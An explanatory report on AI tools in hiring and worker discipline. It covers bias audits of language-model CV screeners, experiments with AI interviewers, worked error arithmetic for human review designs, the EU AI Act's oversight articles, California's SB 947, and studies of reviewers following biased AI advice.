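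*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) proposes a test in which researchers change how a CV presents the candidate but not what the candidate can do, and count how often the winner of a pair changes. This measures inconsistency, which is not quite the same as error, because a change of winner may introduce a mistake or correct one. In either case, an applicant's chances depend on phrasing that has nothing to do with the job.

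### CVs that differ only in the name

The usual test for discrimination, the correspondence experiment, predates automated hiring tools. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that are alike except for a signal of race or gender, usually the name. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the largest recent experiment of this kind in the United States, in which more than 83,000 applications went to 108 of the country's largest employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women did equally well on average, but companies differed widely, with some favouring men and others women.

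Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied this design but replaced the employers with 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched fictitious candidates to about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each model acted as an HR manager and decided whether to offer a phone interview to each candidate in 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. A second test, with 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models, compared men and women. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. Brackets mark gaps that chance could explain, allowing for the number of models tested.

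| Who screened | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at 108 US employers (Kline and colleagues) | +2.1 | No clear gap |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | (−0.18) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | (−0.37) | (−0.03) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |

The 2023 model favoured White applicants by almost exactly as much as the human recruiters had. Gao and colleagues call its gap larger than the human one, but they compare it with a different estimate, the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues calculated within employers. No later model significantly favoured White applicants or men. Most leaned slightly the other way, and the largest racial gap was 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants, from Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model.

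These averages understate how much a name can matter to one person. Changing the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer in 3,643 pairs (15%). Roughly 60% of those changes helped the Black applicant and 40% helped the White one, so most of them cancelled out in the average. Some of the changes probably reflect sensitivity to particular names rather than to race, but an applicant could still miss an interview because of them. The best model on this measure changed its answer in about 2% of pairs.

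A gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the selection rates. If a tool advances 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 0.94. If it advances 9% and 6%, the gap is still three points, but the ratio is 0.67.

System-wide averages can also hide differences. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes an audit of a public employment service's semi-automated process, based on about 497,000 records matching candidates to vacancies. Results were roughly equal across groups overall, but there were disparities by salary and age and for particular combinations of characteristics.

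### Why the studies disagree

Other tests have found bias against women, bias against men, or very little of either. The results differ partly because the models differ in age. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), the study cited most often in warnings about AI hiring, tested three embedding models, an older type of software that turns texts into numbers and measures how closely a CV matches a job description. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found racial and gender disparities, with women's names coming out ahead in only 11.1% of cases. By 2025, An and colleagues had found that a GPT model scoring about 361,000 CVs gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. It would be a mistake to cite the 2024 result as a description of the chatbots that recruiters use now.

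But the age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men in November 2026. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The CVs came from a public dataset that Wilson and Caliskan had also used. Five models then estimated a salary for each candidate, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was between 1% and 3% higher for men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between racial groups varied more from model to model.

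The results differ partly because the models were given different questions. A DeepSeek model advanced women more often in Gao and colleagues' test, while a DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' test estimated higher salaries for men. The tests may have used different versions, but a single model could select women for interviews more often and also estimate lower salaries for them. A firm that audits only its shortlist would miss the bias in salary estimates.

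The studies also signalled gender differently. Gao and colleagues changed only the name, while Keita and colleagues also changed pronouns and descriptive words, so that a woman might be an "understanding" professional and a man a "technical" one. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues tested the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns. The masculine words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role tested, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. Much of the gap therefore came from wording. It is debatable whether that counts as gender bias. A woman who calls herself technical would get much of the benefit, but real men and women do describe themselves differently when they apply.

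The surrounding text in a prompt can also create bias that a simple test doesn't find. When Karvonen and Marks (2025, summarised by Keita and colleagues) added realistic context to hiring prompts, instructions to avoid bias stopped working, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Castleman and colleagues also found that some models favoured Black and female candidates for certain jobs, such as software engineering. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste surname in any of the four models they tested.

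All these researchers tested general-purpose models, mostly with short prompts they wrote themselves. Vendors' products add instructions, filters and scoring, so a good test result for a model doesn't show that a product built on it works well. The newest model in Gao and colleagues' audit dates from April 2026, and several providers have released stronger models since.

### AI that favours AI-written CVs

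Applicants now use language models to write their CVs, and employers use them to read those CVs. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether this affects who gets through. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each from the rest of the CV. They then gave a model its own summary and the human one and asked it to choose the stronger. Since both described the same candidate, a consistent preference could not reflect the candidate's merit.

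The five larger models all strongly preferred their own writing. After adjusting for length, tone, grammar and other measurable features, the researchers put the bias at 67% to 82%. This is the probability of choosing the AI summary minus the probability of choosing the human one, so 82% means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time. Smaller models showed less bias, and one showed none. The models chose their own summaries even where human judges preferred the original, so they were not simply recognising better prose. However, only nine people judged those pairs.

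To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Five candidates each appeared twice, once with a human summary and once with an AI one, and the model picked four finalists from the ten versions. The AI versions were between 23% and 60% more likely to make the shortlist across occupations, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Real effects may be smaller, because the models in the paired test were given only the summaries, while a recruiter's tool usually also has a work history and a job to fill.

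Applicants who use no AI are the most clearly disadvantaged. The evidence is weaker for the title's suggestion that applicants need to guess which model the employer uses. When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own.

Employers can reduce this bias. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for one model, but only from 72% to 60% for another. Adding two small models with little bias and taking a majority vote cut it to between 23% and 30% for all three models tested. Small models are cheap to run, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether these ones choose candidates well.

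### When AI conducts the interview

The best evidence with real jobs at stake comes from an experiment on interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the experiment, run with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose between the two.

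In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test of language and analytical skills, then decided whether to make an offer. The experiment therefore tested AI as a way to collect information for a human decision.

| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
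| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more people still employed after a month. Recruiters knew which applicants the AI had interviewed and may have judged them more generously, which could explain the extra offers. But about 56% of offers after AI interviews led to at least a month's employment, compared with 53% after human interviews, so the recruiters do not seem to have lowered their standards. Jabarian and Henkel also report in their 2026 revision that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

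The AI's advantage probably came from sticking to the interview guide. Half of its interviews covered ten or more of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% ended because the applicant would not talk to an AI. Even so, 78% of applicants who had a choice chose the AI. PSG's recruiters had not expected such results. Nearly half had predicted lower retention after AI interviews, and only 13% predicted higher.

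The experiment covered one recruitment firm, one country and one kind of job, with interviews of 10 to 20 minutes. Jabarian said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that the technology probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. Because nobody tracked the rejected applicants, the experiment can't show whether either kind of interview led to fewer false rejections. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

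Aka and colleagues tested AI interviews for technical jobs at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. In the first of two experiments, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether the recruiter would see the resulting report or only the CV and an automated CV score. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted, without knowing which candidates had been chosen with the report. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

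The second experiment placed the AI interview in a normal hiring process with 34,493 applicants. Each group had 35 finalists, and 19 passed in the group with the AI interview, compared with 12 in the group without it. With numbers this small, chance alone could produce such a gap about 15% of the time, although the result is stronger after adjusting for differences between the candidates. Both experiments measured whether candidates passed another interview, not how well they performed in the job.

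About 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview did not complete it, and in practice recruiters ignored them. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded interviews assessed by AI, using roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring these interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and the most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to leave. An employer that measures its tool's accuracy on completed interviews will not count these losses, although it may lose more good candidates this way than through wrong scores.

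### How well people choose

Human interviewers, the standard against which hiring tools can be compared, predict job performance less accurately than many employers might assume. Psychologists measure a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the validity of structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions, at 0.42, the highest for any common method. The estimate for unstructured interviews was 0.19.

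If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.42 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates will be the better worker about 64% of the time. At 0.19 the figure is 56%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from chance. These figures aren't comparable with Claude Sonnet 4's 96%, because the model only had to identify which CV listed more qualifications, while the interviewers were predicting job performance.

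Even the human figures are uncertain, because they depend on assumptions about rejected applicants. Employers can compare scores with performance only among the people they hired, most of whom scored well, and this makes a method look less predictive than it is. Earlier researchers corrected for this, but Sackett and colleagues argue that they often overcorrected. The revisions by Sackett and colleagues lowered many estimates by 0.10 to 0.20, though some psychologists dispute the new method. Few doubt that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones.

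### Which claims of superiority have support

There is good evidence that AI can interview at least as well as people for entry-level customer-service jobs, where a large randomised experiment compared the two directly. For junior technical jobs, there is weaker evidence that recruiters choose better with an AI interview report than without one. People made the final decision in both cases, so neither result supports letting the software reject applicants by itself.

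There is also some evidence that software can screen CVs better than people. Aka and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Cowgill in which a machine-learning screener improved on human reviewers' selections and chose more unconventional candidates for interview. That model was built for screening, so the result may not extend to a general chatbot given a job description. Recent tests of language models on CVs mostly compare the models with a known answer or with each other. These comparisons can show that a model makes mistakes, but not whether a recruiter would make more with the same CVs.

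The evidence partly supports the claim that AI is less biased. Several recent models show smaller racial gaps than the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers, and some show no gap that researchers could detect. But this compares human decisions in real hiring with models' answers to one fixed prompt. Employers also differ widely, so a firm whose recruiters already treat applicants equally would gain no fairness from using AI and could introduce a bias it didn't have.

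To show that its product picks better employees, a developer needs evidence about job performance and a comparison with the people or method the product would replace. A developer that reports only how well its customers' hires have done leaves out that comparison and any information about the applicants the product rejected.

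## How human review before a decision is designed

In both experiments that favoured AI interviews, recruiters still decided which candidates went forward. Employers that want a person to check screening scores or disciplinary alerts in the same way must choose which cases reach the reviewer, what the reviewer sees and in what order, how long they have, what they may change and what they record. These choices largely determine how many mistakes a review can catch.

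### The parts of a review

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score drivers' safety. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. If the company had asked a supervisor to check the scores, the supervisor could have spotted the mistake in seconds from the video clips, but not from a monthly total alone.

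Sometimes the system's data lacks a fact the reviewer needs. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, relays complaints from Amazon Flex drivers that they lost their work because of road works, traffic jams or locked apartment buildings. An accurate log of late deliveries can still omit the cause of a delay, so the reviewer has to ask the driver.

A supervisor who reads a "high risk" label before watching an ambiguous clip may see it differently from one who watches the clip first. The screen can also make one answer easier than the other. At a hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026), a union representative cited reports that Amazon's warehouse system automatically generates dismissal papers for workers who exceed their unpaid time off, even by a few minutes. A manager who receives completed papers can approve the dismissal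 by signing them, but has to build a case to oppose it.

The main drawback of human review before a decision is the time it takes. Reading 1,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or just over two working weeks. An employer that will pay for only 40 hours can spend less than two and a half minutes on each application, or select 300 and spend eight minutes on each.

Some reviewers can only delay a decision, while others can reverse it or switch the system off. A supervisor who can clear a driver after a false camera alert but can't get the camera's settings changed will probably see the same alert the next day.

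Finally, the reviewer should record the decision, the reason and the evidence they looked at. If the employer asks for a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the system, agreeing is quicker. Asking for a one-sentence reason in both cases removes that difference.

### When review reduces errors

Reviewers correct some of the system's mistakes and add some of their own. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly reverse. The error rate after review is then:

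*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term of the formula counts the errors that reviewers leave in place, and the second counts the new ones they introduce. The screening tool in the earlier example had an error rate of 12%. If reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of its correct outputs and fix half of its errors, the final rate is 6% plus 4.4%, or 10.4%. If they fix only 30% of its errors, the final rate is 12.8%, which is worse than no review. Review breaks even when *ec* equals (1 − *e*)*f*, so in this example reviewers reduce the error rate only if they correct more than about 37% of the tool's errors.

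The standard for reviewers is this high because the tool gets 880 of the 1,000 applications right and 120 wrong, which gives reviewers over seven times as many chances to introduce an error as to correct one. A more accurate tool raises the standard further. If the tool had a 4% error rate, reviewers who caught every mistake but still reversed 5% of the correct outputs would raise the error rate to 4.8%. An employer could therefore upgrade its software, keep the same reviewers and find that they now make the results worse.

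Few employers know their own values of *c* and *f*, though researchers have measured in experiments how well reviewers catch mistakes. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. Rejecting a qualified applicant can deprive that person of a job, while advancing an unqualified one may waste only an hour of the employer's time on an interview.

### Reviewing every case

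The tool in the worked example correctly advanced 160 applicants and correctly rejected 720. It also made 40 false rejections and 80 false acceptances. Suppose a recruiter reads all the files, fixes half the errors and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct outputs.

The recruiter corrects 60 of the tool's errors by accepting 20 qualified applicants it had rejected and rejecting 40 unqualified ones it had passed. But the recruiter also adds 44 new errors by rejecting eight qualified applicants and accepting 36 unqualified ones. The review takes 83 hours and reduces the total number of errors by 16, to 104, of which 28 are false rejections and 76 are false acceptances.

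Reviewing every file is the most expensive way to check the tool's outputs, but it gives every applicant a chance of having an error corrected. Because nearly nine in ten outputs are correct, a recruiter who always agrees with the tool will usually be right and may stop reading closely. An employer short of time can also cut the review from 83 hours to under six by allowing 20 seconds a file, without changing the written procedure.

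### Reviewing only adverse decisions

An employer may have only rejections checked, since those are the decisions that hurt people. In the example, the recruiter would read 760 files in about 63 hours. With the same values of *c* and *f*, false rejections fall from 40 to 20, compared with 28 when the recruiter reviews everyone. But the recruiter also advances 36 unqualified applicants, and nobody checks the 80 unqualified applicants the tool had already advanced. Total errors rise to 136, or 13.6%.

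Only 40 of the 760 rejections were wrong, so the recruiter would have to catch more than 90% of those errors to reduce the total number of wrong decisions. An employer that struggles to fill its vacancies might still want the review, because it adds 56 people to interview, 20 of them qualified. The review never turns a pass into a rejection, so it can only help the applicants it covers, but those who had already passed face more competition.

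The design suits discipline better than hiring. A monitoring system may flag a few workers out of hundreds, and the rest aren't harmed if nobody reviews their records. The reviewer will miss misconduct that the system overlooked, but that mostly harms the employer. Workers face a more serious problem if the system flags some people more readily than others for the same behaviour. A manager who sees only the flagged cases may confirm that a night-shift worker took long breaks without learning that half the day shift did too.

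### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A third design sets a confidence threshold. The software decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a person. For example, it might advance applicants who score above 70, reject those below 40 and send the rest to a recruiter.

Suppose this middle band contains 300 applicants and 84 of the tool's 120 errors. The recruiter reviews it in 25 hours, correcting 42 errors and introducing about 11 new ones. This reduces the total to about 89 errors, fewer than remain after a review of every file, and takes less than a third of the time. The recruiter introduces fewer errors than in a full review because the band contains fewer correct outputs to reverse.

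That result depends on the errors being concentrated in the middle band. If the band had the same error rate as a random 300 files, it would contain only 36 errors, and the review would cut the total only to 115. The result also depends on the recruiter being as good at hard cases as at easy ones. If the recruiter corrected 40% of the errors in the band and wrongly reversed 15% of its correct outputs, the two effects would almost cancel out, and the employer would have paid for 25 hours of reading for almost no benefit.

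This design misses the errors the system makes with high confidence. A tool that doesn't recognise a foreign degree may give an engineer a score of 15, far below the band. A tool can also assign an average score with high confidence, so a score near the cut-off isn't necessarily uncertain. A true confidence figure should be calibrated, meaning that the system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. An employer would struggle to check this for the applicants it rejected.

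Also reviewing a random sample of 50 high-confidence decisions would take about four more hours and might reveal a recurring mistake. But no person would review the decisions about the other 650 applicants, so laws on solely automated decisions could still apply to those decisions.

### Judging before seeing the score

In the fourth design, the recruiter reads each file and records a provisional decision before seeing the software's score. If the two agree, the decision stands; otherwise, the recruiter or a colleague reviews the file again.

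Suppose the recruiter, working alone, is right about 85% of applicants and makes mistakes unrelated to the tool's. The two will then agree on 766 of the 1,000 applicants, and only 18 of those decisions will be wrong. The 234 disagreements need a second look, which at five minutes each adds nearly 20 hours and brings the total to about 103. If the second look gets 70% of them right, 88 errors remain overall. If the recruiter instead accepts the tool's answer every time, there are 120 errors, the same number as with the tool alone. The second look must be right more than about 56% of the time to reduce errors below that number.

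The employer loses the time savings that probably led it to buy the tool, but it gets a record of what the recruiter thought before seeing the score and a count of how often the recruiter changed their mind afterwards.

This design misses mistakes that the recruiter and the tool share. If both mark people down for career gaps, both will reject a good candidate who took two years off, and nobody will look again. Shared mistakes are especially likely when the tool was trained on the same recruiter's past decisions. The design also fails if the software has removed applicants before the recruiter starts reading.

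The table shows the costs and results in the example. The figures for the last two designs depend on extra assumptions, so they aren't enough to determine which design is best.

| Design | Files read | Hours | Errors left | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 120 | Every error stands |
| Every case | 1,000 | 83 | 104 | Little time or attention for each file |
| Rejections only | 760 | 63 | 136, but only 20 false rejections | False acceptances |
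| Uncertain cases | 300 | 25 | 89 | Confident errors |
| Person judges first | 1,000, and 234 of them twice | 103 | 88 | Mistakes that person and tool share |

Employers can combine these designs. An employer with limited time could send uncertain cases to a recruiter and hide the score until the recruiter has decided, which would also keep the recruiter from copying it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

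For high-risk systems, which include those that rank applicants or evaluate workers, the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the deployer, but it doesn't prescribe any of the four designs. Article 14, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to build the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Article 26 covers the staff the deployer chooses to oversee it. Both duties apply to hiring and worker management from December 2027.

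The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to enable reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its "capacities and limitations" and to interpret its output correctly. For example, a recruiter should know if the tool performs badly on certain kinds of CV.

*Article 14* states that reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Software that emails a rejection before the recruiter can open the file would be hard to reconcile with the power to disregard or override an output. The power to interrupt applies to the whole system, so a recruiter who notices that the tool is rejecting everyone with a foreign degree could halt it instead of correcting the rejections one by one.

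The Act's provision on automation bias is weaker. Developers only have to enable awareness of the bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). A warning on the screen might be enough, even though a recruiter who knows about the bias can still be subject to it. Hiding the score until the recruiter has decided would address the problem more directly, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It sets no minimum time per case, but an employer that expects a recruiter to check 180 files an hour has probably not provided that support, though the wording leaves room for argument. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for businesses, suggests that a recruiting tool needs trained HR staff, an override for every automatic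 rejection, an indicator of possible bias and a record of all decisions. The training and the override follow closely from the Act, while the bias indicator is more a suggestion about how to comply.

It isn't yet clear how regulators will check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that an override button exists and that staff have taken a course. To learn whether reviewers catch mistakes, the inspector could add files with known errors to the queue, then count how many of them the reviewers correct and how many correct outputs they reverse. Those counts would give *c* and *f*. An employer whose reviewers never press the button could pass the checklist but fail the test with known errors.

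That distinction matters if too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all, as the economist Johannes Walter warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks. Reviewers who introduce more errors than they fix do not seem to serve that aim, however well trained they are.

### California's SB 947

California has a narrower rule, a ban that applies to discipline and dismissal decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. While the bill awaited his signature, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) noted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state had such a ban.

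GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the person can't do so, or concludes that the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use that output for the decision. An employer that doesn't rely primarily on the output has no duty to corroborate, and the Act doesn't define "primarily".

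SB 947 does not govern hiring. A California employer that rejects 760 applicants by score has no duty under it to have anyone read their files, although the state's privacy rules on automated decisions may apply. The Act requires review of adverse decisions only, and sets no minimum time for the review or training requirement for the reviewer. It also calls for the reviewer to corroborate the decision, which suggests that the reviewer starts from the system's answer and looks for support.

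Under the Act, a reviewer may corroborate a decision with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or with other evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, work products, peer reviews or witness interviews. The reviewer can therefore rely entirely on the system's own data.

Whether the review catches a mistake depends on the type of mistake. At the Senate hearing, Shane Gusman of the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, described cameras that report a driver as drowsy when the driver has turned to watch someone who might cross the road. A reviewer can see what happened by watching the footage, which is part of the system's data. But if a faulty sensor records a forklift's speed as too high, a reviewer who checks the sensor's data will find the same wrong number. The data may also be accurate but incomplete, as with the locked gate. The Act forbids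 the employer to use an output that the reviewer has found to be incomplete, but it doesn't require the reviewer to look for missing information.

Some employers will probably do more than this minimum. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), advice from a law firm that represents employers, says that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work products, peer reviews and witness interviews. That is a sensible precaution, but the text does not require it. The text lists those sources only as examples of what a reviewer may use instead of the system's data.

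An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing when announcing the decision, and must state that a person corroborated the output. If someone shows in legal proceedings over the review that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. Employees can't sue under the Act themselves, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it.

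The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour of a manager's time and costs the firm $60, the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds that cost only when the chance of being caught is above 12%. The authorities can also seek other remedies, including punitive damages, so the firm risks more than the $500.

### How SB 947 differs from the bill Newsom vetoed

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. HR Dive reports that the bill covered hiring, promotion, discipline and termination. In his veto message, Newsom shared the concern that employers' unregulated use of these systems could harm workers. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools, and to limits on the use of customer ratings. He considered those ratings a useful way to reward good employees.

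| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Hiring, promotion, discipline, termination and other employment decisions | Discipline and termination |
| People | Employees, independent contractors and job applicants | Employees |
| Notice before use | Required | Not required |
| Customer ratings | Could not be the main input | No such limit |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of 12 months of data | A description of the data used |

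SB 947 was much broader when McNerney, a Democratic state senator, presented it in April 2026. It would have required employers to arrange a review even if a system only assisted with a decision. By June, the bill required a review only when employers relied primarily on the system, but the reviewer still had to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted version requires corroboration instead.

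Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue, replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped deactivation, which is when a platform closes someone's account. The last two changes matter because platform workers featured heavily in the case for regulation. EFF's letter supporting SB 7 cited Amazon Flex drivers, as well as nurses who lost access to gig-work apps after missing shifts because of illness or a broken-down car. SB 947 will not protect such people unless the law treats them as employees.

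Politics may also help explain why Newsom signed this version. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders had said his decisions on a group of AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president.

### The dispute over cost and rigour

The largest cost estimate comes from the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, which put the cost of SB 7 at between $524 million and more than $1 billion a year, mainly for extra HR staff (CalChamber, 2025). That estimate was for a June 2025 version that let workers appeal decisions, including ones about promotions and bonuses. It also assumed that 2% of workers would ask to see all the data the systems had collected about them. SB 947 includes neither the appeal nor such broad access to data, so the estimate is of little use for predicting what the enacted law will cost.

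Employers also objected to the paperwork. In a letter asking Newsom to veto SB 7, CalChamber (2025) and its allies argued that complying with workers' data requests would probably take HR or legal staff dozens of hours. SHRM's *California Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Talking Points* made a similar case against SB 947, warning of extensive documentation and of lawsuits against employers that had acted in good faith. SHRM supported human involvement in principle but wanted the bill limited to high-risk uses. Legislators met some of these objections by removing the private right to sue and requiring a description of the data instead of copies. They did not exempt small employers, which may find even an occasional review and notice awkward if they have no HR staff.

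CalChamber's Ashley Hoffman raised a more practical problem at the April hearing. She described a system that repeatedly reports an employee for driving a forklift too fast. A manager goes to watch and sees nothing wrong, but the alerts resume once the manager leaves. Hoffman said that, as CalChamber understood the bill, the employer could not discipline the driver because nobody could corroborate the alerts.

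This is a fair objection to a rule that demands independent evidence, since people do drive more carefully when their manager is watching. The enacted text largely resolves it by letting the reviewer rely on the forklift's speed data. But this leaves a careful driver less protected if the sensor is faulty. It might be better to test the sensor or put another driver on the same forklift for a day, and an employer could do either without waiting for a dangerous accident.

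The unions' main reply on cost was that some employers had no human check at all. A coalition of supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing website, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. Of those, 20% let it make final decisions without human input. If the survey is right, about 12% of all the managers surveyed did so, though not necessarily for dismissals. For those managers, the law adds a new step. It should mostly add a notice and some record-keeping for managers who already investigate before they dismiss someone.

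The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill with the Teamsters, welcomed the law as a ban on using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data. At the April hearing, its representative had argued that no employer should rubber-stamp a system's output for the sake of efficiency. The law makes rubber-stamping riskier because the employer must state in writing that a person corroborated the output and may have to prove it later. But a brief look at the system's own data might still count as corroboration.

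Both sides accepted that a person should be involved. Hoffman told the senators that firing people every time a machine recommended it would serve neither employers nor employees, and that the disagreement was about when and how review should happen. Senator Dave Cortese offered a reason for review that doesn't depend on how accurate the review is. If a system reports that a driver fell asleep, nobody can question the system under oath, but people at a disciplinary hearing can call the person who reviewed the report and ask what they saw.

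## How well human reviewers catch mistakes

Reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes and miss many others, and results vary too much between experiments to summarize in a single figure. A good test needs cases with known answers and a comparison group that decides without the software. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends also comparing recommendations with and without a stated reason, and checking whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups of applicants. Few studies do all of this. Most hiring studies test either whether people correct a tool's bias or whether they correct its wrong answers.

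### Reviewing a biased tool

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to construction manager. The participants came from an online panel and were not professional recruiters. In each round they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four had similar qualifications, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

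Participants received no AI advice in the first round. In later rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The completely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Since participants had to pick three people, they normally chose two from one group and one from the other. Without AI, they picked two White candidates for high-status jobs in 49% of rounds, about what chance would produce. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only those from the other group. When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured each group about as often as it did.

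The 90% figure implies that each White candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each non-White candidate about 55%, not that nine in ten of the chosen candidates were White. The impact ratio is therefore 0.58, far below the 0.8 threshold. It was about 1 when the same people chose without AI.

Participants who followed the AI did not end up with worse candidates, because the candidates were about equally good. The bias was also hard to notice, since each person saw only one moderately biased round and one completely biased round. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious, but even complete bias made only a modest difference to whether people accepted them. In some conditions, people who rated the recommendations as poor also followed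 them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these people became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Earlier, 528 members of the public had done a five-minute adding task and played a game that measured whether they would repay a loan. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

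A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and Germans, and the rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

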